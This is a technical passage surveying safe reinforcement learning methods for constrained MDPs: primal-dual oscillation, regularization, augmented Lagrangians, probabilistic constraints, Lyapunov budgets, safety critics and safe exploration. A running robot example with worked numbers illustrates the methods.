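The dual variable $\lambda$ is a price on each unit of cost above the limit. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian against the price that minimizes it. A policy over its limit can't win this contest, because a high enough price makes its Lagrangian arbitrarily low. The basic method updates the policy and the price in turn or together:

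$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\big(\nabla J(\theta_k)-\lambda_k\nabla J_C(\theta_k)\big),\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\beta\,(J_C(\theta_k)-d)\big\}.$$

Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 20, or a slow route, with a reward and cost of 0. The policy's only parameter is the probability $q$ of taking the fast route, so the return and the cost return are both $20q$. With a limit of 10 on the cost return, the best feasible policy has $q=0.5$. The optimal multiplier is $\lambda=1$, at which the fast route's reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost is zero. With step sizes $\alpha=0.01$ for the policy and $\beta=0.1$ for the multiplier, each update adds $0.2(1-\lambda)$ to $q$ and $0.1(20q-10)$ to $\lambda$, except that $q$ has to stay between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ can't be negative. The robot starts at $q=0.4$, which satisfies the limit, with $\lambda=0$.

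| Update | Cost return | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 3.43 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.46 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.51 |

The cost passes the limit at the first update, but the Lagrange multiplier is still zero, so the next update raises $q$ by the full 0.2 again. By the time the multiplier exceeds 1, the robot always takes the fast route. The multiplier then keeps rising until the cost is back below the limit, so it is close to its peak when it should be falling, and it drives the cost to zero for three policies in a row. The cost passes the limit again at update 14.

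The Lagrange multiplier reacts late because it is a running total of past excesses, which takes time to grow and shrink. Even with infinitely small steps in the same ratio, the robot's cost would swing between 3.7 and 16.3 forever. Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations, where a larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but no learning rate made them smaller.

Knowing the right multiplier $\lambda$ beforehand wouldn't solve the problem either. At $\lambda=1$ the robot's Lagrangian is 10 for every $q$, so always taking the fast route scores the same as the best feasible policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* warns against treating a CMDP as an ordinary problem with a fixed multiplier, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy".

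### What the averaged guarantee proves

The price update itself shows why averages come out well. The new price is always at least $\lambda_k+\beta(J_C(\theta_k)-d)$. Adding this up over $T$ updates from a starting price of zero gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_C(\theta_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T}{\beta}.$$

If the Lagrange multiplier never exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, the average violation is at most $\lambda_{\max}/(\beta T)$. The robot's policies from update 1 to update 13 have an average cost of 8.7, which is below the limit, even though six consecutive policies exceed it.

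Slater's condition bounds the price that the agent is looking for. CMDPs have a property called strong duality, which means that at the best price $\lambda^*$ no policy's Lagrangian exceeds the best feasible return $J^*$. If some policy $\bar\pi$ has a margin of $\xi$, then $J(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi\le J^*$, and so

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

The robot's slow route has a return of 0 and a margin of 10, so the Lagrange multiplier is at most $(10-0)/10=1$, and in this example it is exactly 1.

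Ding and colleagues use such a bound to analyze NPG-PD, a primal-dual method that follows the natural policy gradient. This is the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, as in CPO. For tabular softmax policies and exact gradients, the average loss of return and the average violation both shrink as $1/\sqrt T$, even though neither the return nor the feasible set is convex. The constants don't depend on the number of states or actions.

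The guarantee applies to the mixture of all the policies in the run. If the robot drew one of its 13 policies at random, it would have a 46 percent chance of getting one that breaks the limit. Averaging the policies' parameters doesn't solve this, because Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) point out in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* that such averaging is generally ill-defined for neural networks. According to Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, practitioners therefore deploy the final policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

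### Switching between reward and cost

The agent can also do without a price. Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, introduced a method that works on either the return or one of the costs at each update:

1. Estimate the return and every cost return of the current policy.
2. If every estimated cost is at most its limit plus a small tolerance $\eta$, add the policy to a list of candidates and take one step that raises the return.
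3. Otherwise, pick any limit that the estimates exceed by more than $\eta$ and take one step that lowers that cost.

After $T$ updates, the algorithm returns one of the candidates at random. The updates can use any policy gradient method, and the first policy need not be feasible.

With steps of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.5, the robot's cost would alternate between 8 and 12. This is much better than alternating between 0 and 20, and it happens because the agent starts reducing the cost as soon as it detects a violation and stops as soon as the violation is gone. Steps of 0.05 would reduce the largest excess from 2 to 1.

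For tabular softmax policies with natural gradient steps, Xu and colleagues prove that the returned policy's loss of return and excess cost both shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. Each individual candidate also has an excess cost of at most the tolerance plus the estimation error, because it passed the check in step 2. Drawing one at random is therefore much less risky than drawing from a primal-dual mixture. But the agent also runs the policies that fail the check, and the theorem does not bound how far they exceed the cost limit or how often they occur.

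The theorem for neural networks adds an error that shrinks only as $m^{-1/8}$ with the network's width $m$, so reducing it to a tenth would take a network 100 million times as wide. Xu and colleagues also present their rate as an improvement on primal-dual methods, whose violation had then been proven to shrink only as $T^{-1/4}$ with function approximation. Ding and colleagues later proved a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for primal-dual methods too, so Xu and colleagues' method no longer has this theoretical advantage.

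Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two simulated tasks, cart-pole and Acrobot (a two-link arm that must swing its tip up to a given height). Each task had two limits, and both methods used TRPO for their steps. Averaged over ten runs, CRPO brought the costs below their limits sooner and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The primal-dual method also ended with a feasible policy, but it enforced the limits too strictly or too loosely during training and earned less reward. It was also very sensitive to the step size for its Lagrange multiplier, and the comparison used the best one Xu and colleagues found. Both methods began with costs above the limits, so neither explored safely.

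### Aiming below the limit

An agent can remove the remaining averaged violation by aiming for $d-\kappa$ instead of $d$, as Bai and colleagues do. An argument that Zuo and colleagues also use shows that this costs little return. Consider a policy that, at the start of each trajectory, chooses the best feasible policy with probability $1-\kappa/\xi$ and the policy $\bar\pi$ with margin $\xi$ otherwise. Its margin is at least $\kappa$, so it satisfies the tighter limit, and its return is lower than $J^*$ by only

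$$\frac{\kappa}{\xi}\,\big(J^*-J(\bar\pi)\big).$$

For the robot, aiming for a cost of 9 reduces the best possible return from 10 to 9. But the cost would still swing, now between 2.7 and 15.3 with infinitely small steps, so the guarantee still covers only the mixture.

### Damping the swing

To make the policies themselves converge, RPG-PD, the 2023 method for last-iterate convergence, adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

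$$\mathcal L_\tau(\theta,\lambda)=\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\theta)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how random the policy's actions are. It ensures that there is only one best policy for each price, and the quadratic term ensures that there is only one best price for each policy. With a common step size $\alpha$, the price update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;(1-\alpha\tau)\lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\theta_k)-d)\big\},$$

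so the price loses a small fraction of its value each time and old violations gradually stop counting. (The method also caps the price.)

The damping makes the policy settle slightly above the limit, because the multiplier $\lambda$ stops changing when $J_C-d=\tau\lambda$. For $\tau=0.1$, the robot's cost would settle at about 10.1. Combining regularization with a slightly tighter limit removes this bias, and the paper shows that the last policy can then satisfy the limit exactly.

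A smaller $\tau$ reduces the bias but also weakens the damping. Let $\Phi_k$ measure the distance from the current policy and price to the point where they settle. Müller and colleagues prove a bound of the form

$$\Phi_{k+1}\le(1-\alpha\tau)^k\,\Phi_1+C\,\frac{\alpha}{\tau}.$$

The step size must be far smaller than $\tau$ to keep the last term small, which makes the first term shrink very slowly. RPG-PD needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ updates before the loss of return and the excess cost are both below $\varepsilon$, and its theorem covers only one limit. Müller and colleagues extended the result to several limits, with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is a million updates for RPG-PD and ten billion for the extension. Both theorems assume that the agent can compute its returns exactly. Müller and colleagues' bound holds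 for every policy after the stated number of updates, but does not cover the policies used earlier in training.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, regularize only the price. For a given policy, the best price is then the excess cost divided by the regularization strength $\omega$. Substituting this price turns the problem into maximizing

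$$J(\theta)-\frac{1}{2\omega}\big[J_C(\theta)-d\big]_+^2,$$

an ordinary quadratic penalty on the excess. Their algorithm, C-PG, reaches the solution by updating the policy and the price in alternation. It works with continuous states and actions and several limits, and its last policy converges to the best feasible one. The proof assumes gradient domination, which means that a policy with a small gradient must be close to the best one. Fisher non-degeneracy served the same purpose in the log-barrier proofs.

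In the extension to deterministic policies, the agent explores during training by adding noise to its actions or by drawing new policy parameters for each trajectory, and the engineer switches the noise off afterward. Montenegro and colleagues prove that, under certain noise models, the resulting policy converges to the best deterministic one. The theorem doesn't cover the noisy policies used during training. A deterministic policy suits machines that have to behave predictably, but the best one can be much worse than the best random policy. The robot's only feasible deterministic policy is always to take the slow route, which has a return of 0 instead of 10.

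Wolf and colleagues drop the Lagrange multiplier and keep only the quadratic penalty. Their task is constrained exploration, in which the agent tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible within a limit. They prove that the last policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. They assume only that a feasible policy exists, which is weaker than Slater's condition.

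### Charging for the current excess at once

A quadratic penalty responds to a violation immediately but leaves a small excess at the end. A price removes the excess but responds late. The augmented Lagrangian combines them. For one limit and a penalty strength $\mu$, Lu and colleagues maximize

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[J_C(\theta)-d+\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\Big]_+^2+\frac{\lambda^2}{2\mu}.$$

The gradient of this expression weights the cost gradient by $[\lambda+\mu(J_C(\theta)-d)]_+$, so any excess over the limit raises the weight immediately, without waiting for the dual update. The agent trains a policy on this objective until it is nearly optimal, then changes $\lambda$ by $\mu/2$ times the excess. If the policy is below its limit, $\lambda$ can fall by at most half, so one very cautious policy can't reduce it to near zero.

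With $\mu=0.5$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero, the robot would settle on a cost of 12 in the first round, because the penalty on an extra unit of cost there is $0+0.5\times2=1$. The dual update raises $\lambda$ to 0.5, and the next round ends at a cost of 11. The following rounds end at 10.5 and 10.25, with the excess halving each time. The cost no longer oscillates, but each of these policies is still slightly above the limit.

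Lu and colleagues prove that after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the last policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and the policy exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Tabular and log-linear policies need about $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations, counting the training within each round. On a small gridworld with a cliff, their method converged smoothly while NPG-PD kept oscillating. On simulated robots from Safety Gymnasium, a version with neural networks performed about as well as CPO and a standard primal-dual version of PPO. The theorem covers only the policy returned at the end, not the many policies that the agent tries within each round.

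### Solving for the policy at each price

In dual descent, an older approach, the agent trains the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier before changing the multiplier. Without regularization, this makes the robot's behaviour worse. Its best policy is to take the fast route at any multiplier below 1 and the slow route at any multiplier above 1, so no sequence of multipliers leads it to $q=0.5$.

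Entropy turns the jump into a smooth curve. The robot's best policy at price $\lambda$ becomes

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which passes through 0.5 at $\lambda=1$. Each price now has exactly one best policy, so finding the right price is enough. In their paper on dual descent, Lu and colleagues prove that this takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy gradient evaluations when they also regularize the price. Most earlier proofs assumed that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, which is rarely true of a real machine. Their proof doesn't need this.

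Training a policy almost to the optimum for every price is slow and awkward in practice, so they also studied what happens if the agent takes only $K$ policy steps per price update. Provided that it trains the first policy accurately, the number of evaluations grows as

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{2+3/2^K}.$$

Taking one step per value of the Lagrange multiplier gives a regularized primal-dual method with an exponent of 3.5 in $1/\varepsilon$, and taking three steps lowers the exponent to about 2.4. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, an exponent of 3.5 means about 3,200 evaluations, ignoring constant factors, compared with ten billion for Müller and colleagues' 2024 theorem. The algorithm then trains a policy at the final multiplier value, and the guarantee applies only to that policy.

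An agent that doesn't know its environment also has to explore while the Lagrange multiplier settles. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves last-iterate convergence in this case. The agent overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried, which makes it try them. For small finite problems, the paper reduces the number of episodes needed from about $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$, and it extends the result to large state spaces whose values have a suitable structure. The guarantee again applies to the final policy, and trying unfamiliar actions makes unsafe policies more likely during learning.

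### Bounding every violation

A bound on strong violation limits the total excess over the whole run. If that total is at most $V$ over $T$ episodes, at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. Müller and colleagues use this to show that the share of clearly unsafe episodes tends to zero under their regularized method. A slight shift in the limit extends the result to episodes with any excess. But with their violation bound of $T^{0.93}$, the guaranteed upper bound on the share of unsafe episodes falls extremely slowly.

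The simulations by Müller and colleagues look much better than that. On a random problem with five states and five actions, the ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking the limit throughout the run, while the swings of the regularized version died out. The ordinary method still did better on averaged violation, which shows how misleading that measure can be. Müller and colleagues chose the step size and regularization by experiment, because the theorem's values would have needed many episodes to show any benefit.

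Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced the growth of the total excess to $\sqrt T$. They removed the delay in the penalty weight, which is zero if the current policy appears to satisfy the limit and a fixed high value if it doesn't. The high value is large enough that breaking the limit never gives a better result. For the robot, any weight above 1 would make every policy with $q>0.5$ worse than the best feasible one. Ordinary policy updates may not work when the weight jumps like this, so Stradi and colleagues use an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary can change in every episode.

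To set the large penalty, the agent must know the largest margin any policy can achieve. It also judges each policy by the lowest cost consistent with its data, whereas a log-barrier method uses the highest. Early in learning, when data are few, the agent can therefore judge an unsafe policy to be safe and not penalize it. This helps the agent explore, but the proof allows violations until the data rule them out. The paper is purely theoretical, and its theorem doesn't imply that the last policy converges.

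Zuo and colleagues get the total down to a near-constant by combining regularization with a safety buffer that shrinks over time. In episode $t$ the agent aims for $d-\kappa_t$, and its excess cost is at most

$$\big[\,c_1\sqrt{\Phi_t}+c_2\tau_t-\kappa_t\,\big]_+ ,$$

where the first term comes from policy and price not having settled yet and the second from regularization. Since episodes can't offset one another here, the buffer has to cover the error in the same episode. Zuo and colleagues therefore let both the buffer and the regularization shrink as $t^{-1/6}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is no faster than any of the errors. Once the buffer is larger than the errors, the excess is zero.

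This safety slows learning. A buffer that shrinks as $t^{-1/6}$ takes a million times as many episodes to fall to a tenth of its size, and until then the agent gives up return it could safely have earned. In the experiments with a fixed limit, the method earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGPD, a regularized method without the buffer. Removing the regularization and keeping the buffer brought the oscillations back, so the buffer alone doesn't keep the policies safe.

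The opening phase, in which the theorem gives no protection, can also be very long. With five-step episodes, as in the experiments, the formula for its length gives about 20 million episodes even if every other constant is 1.

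## Limits on every state or whole trajectory instead of on averages

Suppose the cost return counts collisions and the limit is 0.1 per episode. An agent can meet this limit with every policy it runs and still be expected to collide 100 times in 1,000 training episodes. Safe exploration in the usual sense permits this because it limits the average cost of each policy, not the cost of any single episode. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that brushes against shelves, but not for a car among pedestrians.

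### From an average to a probability

The simplest remedy is a much tighter limit. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe states in an episode. If the episode has any unsafe state, $N$ is at least 1, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(N\ge1)\le\mathbb{E}[N].$$

With a cost of 1 for each unsafe state and no discounting, a limit of $p$ on the cost return therefore keeps the chance of any unsafe state at or below $p$. Any method for CMDPs can enforce such a limit. (With discounting it has to be tighter still. At $\gamma=0.99$, an unsafe state 200 steps into an episode adds only 0.13 to the cost return.)

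The converse doesn't hold, so this approach rejects some policies that are safe enough. A policy that spends 20 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 1,000 has an expected count of 0.02. A limit of 0.01 rules it out, although its chance of an unsafe episode is only a tenth of what the designer would accept. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, show that for an episode of $T$ steps, limiting the count instead of the probability lowers the best achievable return by at most $\lambda pT$, where $\lambda$ is the optimal penalty on one unsafe state. They assume that the policy class can represent every policy.

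Small probabilities also add up over a long run. At $p=0.01$, 1,000 episodes include up to 10 unsafe ones on average. As with the failure probability over 1,000 updates, keeping the chance of any unsafe episode to 5 percent requires a risk of about 0.00005 per episode. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a single policy is that safe would take about 60,000 safe episodes in a row. An agent that learns over 1,000 episodes can't get this assurance from counting failures, so the assurance has to come from assumptions about the environment or from the agent's prior knowledge.

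### Policy gradients for the chance of a safe trajectory

Instead of going through the expected count, the agent can limit the probability itself. To do that by gradient steps, it needs the gradient of the chance that a whole trajectory stays safe. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived it for a safe starting state:

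$$\nabla\Pr(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\text{every state is safe}\}\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the REINFORCE formula with the trajectory's return replaced by 1 if the whole trajectory is safe and 0 if it isn't. The transition probabilities drop out as before.

In this form, an unsafe episode contributes nothing to the estimate. If the first policy crashes in 99 episodes out of 100, the agent learns about safety only from the one safe episode. Subtracting a baseline should help. With a baseline of 0.9, a safe episode has a weight of 0.1 and an unsafe one a weight of −0.9, so the update moves the policy away from the actions that led to the crash.

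Chen and colleagues tested the basic formula in a simulation where an agent crosses a square map with five round obstacles. They added the safety gradient to the reward gradient with a fixed weight. With a weight of 6, the agent learned a safe route in 40,000 episodes, but the hardest setting took two million. Larger weights made more episodes safe but lowered the reward. The designer has to find the right weight by trial, so the method does not enforce a chosen probability of safety. In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues derived a less noisy gradient and used a primal-dual method to adjust the weight, but they proved feasibility only on average.

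A method called RSGF-RL comes closer to a guarantee for every policy. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it on a gradient formula that includes a baseline and works for any bounded measure of a whole trajectory. Let $J_C$ be the chance that a trajectory is unsafe. The agent looks for the direction $\xi$ closest to the reward gradient that satisfies

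$$g_C^\top\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le\alpha\,(d-J_C),$$

where $g_C$ is the gradient of $J_C$ and the designer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It then adds $h\xi$ to the parameters. If the step size $h$ is at most $\beta/L$, the familiar quadratic bound gives

$$J_C(\theta+h\xi)\le J_C(\theta)+h\Big(g_C^\top\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\Big)\le J_C(\theta)+\alpha h\,\big(d-J_C(\theta)\big).$$

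One update therefore uses up at most a fraction $\alpha h$ of the margin. With $\alpha h=0.1$, a margin of 0.02 is still at least 0.018 after one update. If the policy starts above the limit, the same inequality makes the excess shrink by at least a tenth per update.

With estimated gradients, Mestres and colleagues prove that the excess of every policy stays below a fixed amount with high probability, provided that the first policy is feasible and the problem for $\xi$ always has a solution. This amount combines estimator bias and sampling error, and only the sampling error falls with more trajectories. An engineer who knows the amount can tighten the limit accordingly to get exact feasibility. However, large networks can require a very large number of trajectories. For a million parameters, gradient components no larger than 1, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.001 per update,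 the formula gives about 4.4 billion trajectories for each update.

They used the method with PPO's biased gradient estimates to train whole-body skills for a humanoid robot and collision-free flight for a small drone. The learning took place in simulation, so the hardware tests covered only the finished policies, which worked on the real machines without further training. They also acknowledge that the practical version doesn't meet all the theory's assumptions.

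*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also follows the gradient of the probability that a trajectory violates the constraint. Its policies take into account how much of the episode's cost budget remains. The algorithm trains against a stricter limit and rounds the remaining budget conservatively, so an accepted policy meets the original limit whenever the error bounds hold.

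### A cost budget for every state

Another way to get more control is to break one limit on the whole trajectory into many limits on single decisions. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, do this with a Lyapunov function, an idea from control theory. Here it assigns each state $s$ a budget $W(s)$ for all future cost. The starting state's budget must be at most $d$, and in every state the policy must satisfy

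$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(s,a)+\gamma W(s')\big]\le W(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The cost of one step plus the next state's budget must fit within the present budget. Applying the inequality at the first step, then the second and so on shows that the total expected cost is at most $W(s_0)\le d$.

A feasible current policy provides suitable budgets. Let $m=d-J_C$ be its margin, and let $W(s)$ be its expected future cost from $s$ plus $m$. The condition on a new policy $\pi'$ then becomes

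$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le(1-\gamma)\,m\quad\text{in every state }s.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a margin of $m=2$, the new policy may raise the expected cost by up to $(1-\gamma)m=0.02$ in each state. By the performance difference identity, the total cost then rises by at most $m$, whichever states the new policy visits, so the update is safe without a trust region. CPO lacks this guarantee because it restricts only the average over the old policy's states.

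In the two-room example from the trust region discussion, the robot had a cost return of 0.01 and a limit of 0.03, and CPO would have accepted, based on its estimate, a policy whose true cost return was 0.04. Suppose the robot instead divides its margin of 0.02 equally between the rooms. It may then raise its probability of going from the first room to the second from 0.1 to 0.2, but its probability of being careless in the second room only from 0.1 to 0.11. The true cost return is then at most 0.022. The robot stays safe but leaves part of its margin unused, because the second room's limit is applied as if the robot always went there.

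Chow and others proved in earlier work that, for finite problems with known dynamics, an algorithm of this type keeps every policy feasible and never lowers the return. A real robot has infinitely many states and unknown dynamics, so Chow and colleagues propose two approximations.

The first method adjusts the policy's parameters. It replaces the limits on single states with one linear limit, averaged over states that the current policy visited. With this change the budgets no longer guarantee safety, and the paper shows that the resulting method is essentially CPO without its line search.

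The second approach corrects each action just before the agent takes it, whereas PCPO projects a whole policy once per update. The agent learns a cost critic and computes its slope $q$ with respect to the action, at the action $\bar a$ that the current feasible policy would take. In its simplest form, the correction replaces a proposed action $a$ with

$$a'=a-\left[\frac{q^\top(a-\bar a)-(1-\gamma)m}{\|q\|^2}\right]_+q .$$

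This is the closest action whose predicted extra cost is within the allowance. If the current policy would steer by 0.2, the proposal is 0.8 and the slope is 0.5, the predicted extra cost is 0.3. With an allowance of 0.1, the correction reduces the steering to 0.4, where the predicted extra cost is 0.1. The formula becomes the last layer of the policy network, so ordinary policy gradient training can take it into account.

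Safety depends on how accurately the critic estimates costs. If it underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, the correction lets that action through, and the linear approximation adds further error. Chow and colleagues say that their algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" when neural networks estimate the costs. They suggest aiming for a cost below the limit and, if a policy breaks the limit, updating it only to reduce cost.

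In their simulated locomotion tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, while a primal-dual method hovered around the limit. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than adjusting parameters. In a harder navigation task, all the methods ended up above the limit, which applied to the total impact energy of collisions so that the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it.

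The researchers then ran one of the policies trained with action correction on a 150-kilogram robot in an office. It travelled 500 metres through narrow corridors and around people, avoided obstacles, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. This is encouraging evidence about the final policy, but the robot didn't learn in the office.

### Rejecting actions that look too risky

A critic can also veto actions instead of correcting them. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks where an episode ends at the first catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot's fall. Each episode therefore has at most one failure, so the expected number of failures equals the probability of failure and Markov's inequality holds with equality.

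Their critic estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. Training deliberately makes it pessimistic. Besides fitting the observed failures, it raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The agent uses the critic twice, once to limit the policy update, which also has a trust region, and again when it acts:

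1. Draw an action from the current policy.
2. Run it if its estimated risk is at most $(1-\gamma)(d-\hat p)$, where $d$ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat p$ the share of recent episodes that failed.
3. Otherwise draw again.

The threshold is the same as the allowance in the Lyapunov method, but it applies to the whole risk instead of the increase in expected cost, which makes it extremely strict. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. Once the failure rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The implementation therefore draws 100 candidate actions and runs the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold.

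Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every updated policy satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the failure rate, $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The last term is CPO's overshoot. The critic's pessimism is meant to cancel it but can't at ordinary settings. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and the paper's worst-case value of 2 for $\varepsilon_C$, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28, but the paper caps risk estimates at 1, so an advantage can't be overestimated by more than 2. Cancelling the overshoot would require a trust region smaller than about 0.00005.

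The proof also assumes that every action the agent runs has passed the test, but when the agent falls back to the least risky candidate, that action may not have passed. The agent can't check $\Delta$ either, because it would have to know the true risks.

The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. On simulated navigation, object-pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. But quite a few failures occurred even with the limit set to zero, mostly in the first 500 or so episodes. The critic starts untrained, and the agent has no other information about danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent has to fail a few times before it can learn to recognize failure.

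### Handing control to a policy known to be safe

An agent can avoid those first failures if it starts with a cautious policy that already works. Engineers can often train one in a simulator or from old data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as a backup in a method called SOOPER. At each step, the agent adds two numbers:

- the discounted cost it has run up so far in the episode
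- a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if it takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy.

If the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the safe policy chooses the action. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent takes a proposed action with an estimated remaining cost of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5.

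This works because the agent takes a new action only if switching to the safe policy right afterwards would keep the expected total below the limit. At the next step, it either takes another action that passes the same test or switches to the safe policy.

The agent also learns a model of the environment and uses it to train the new policy. In the model, an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would have to step in, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid these interventions when it can earn more reward by itself. Because the safety test is built into the model, ordinary actor-critic training works without a weighted safety penalty. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages exploration.

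Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy used in every episode has an expected cost within the limit, and that the average return approaches the best possible. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, known bounds on how complex the dynamics are and how fast they vary, and a starting policy that is safe under every model consistent with prior knowledge. The model's uncertainty estimates must also be well calibrated.

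The proof turns that uncertainty into a safe cost estimate by adding a penalty at every step. Suppose the state has nine dimensions, $\gamma=0.99$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, costs and the kernel bound are at most 1, and the true dynamics always lie within one reported standard deviation. Even then, an uncertainty of 0.001 about the next state adds about 4 to the estimated cost of that step. The practical version measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, which has no such guarantee because all the networks could be wrong in the same way.

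In simulations whose dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy, SOOPER was the only method that stayed within its limits on all five tasks. The researchers also trained it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get around three tyres. Unlike the office robot and the humanoid, the car learned in the real world. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the safe policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout.

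Although SOOPER intervenes at single steps, its theorem limits an expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit. This could happen, for example, if the car skids into a position from which even the safe policy runs up a high cost. A designer could use Markov's inequality here too. Wendl and colleagues leave direct high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the pessimistic penalty with a set of randomly sampled models. A policy must meet a slightly tightened limit in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close to the real dynamics, the policy is also safe in the real system. The guarantee again covers the expected cost of every episode. However, their formula requires at least 200 million samples for a state with four dimensions, a complexity bound of 3 and a failure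 probability of 0.05. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover so few.

### Safety at every step on a known map

A guarantee for every step is possible if the agent knows where its actions lead. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) introduces COLSAFE-MDP, a method that doesn't use policy gradients. It is designed for problems such as moving a planetary rover across a grid of cells. The rover knows which cell each move leads to, but it has to learn how hazardous each cell is and how much reward the cell offers.

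The rover starts in a set of cells known to be safe and takes noisy measurements as it moves. A weighted average of nearby measurements gives an estimate of each cell's hazard, with a confidence interval around it. The rover also knows a constant $\ell$ that limits how fast the hazard can change with distance. It certifies a new cell $s$ if some already certified cell $s'$ satisfies

$$u(s')+\ell\,\|s-s'\|\le\text{limit},$$

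where $u(s')$ is the upper end of the confidence interval. With a limit of 0.55, $\ell=0.08$ and an upper bound of 0.45 at $s'$, a neighbouring cell can have a hazard of at most 0.53, so it qualifies. The rover must also be able to reach the new cell and get back through certified cells, since a safe cell with no safe exit would be a trap. It first explores where it is most uncertain about the hazard, then looks for the best route within the certified area.

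The safety proof is by induction. The starting cells are safe, and as long as the confidence intervals hold, each newly certified cell is safe too. Murali and colleagues choose the intervals so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they all hold for every cell and every time step. With that probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell, however many episodes it runs. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost.

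In a test on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where a slope above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, the method never entered an unsafe cell. The comparison method, based on Gaussian processes, entered one once and took 10.73 seconds to finish exploring, against 0.79 for the new method. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 safe cells, against 674, but the first figure can't be a count of distinct cells because the grid has only 1,600.

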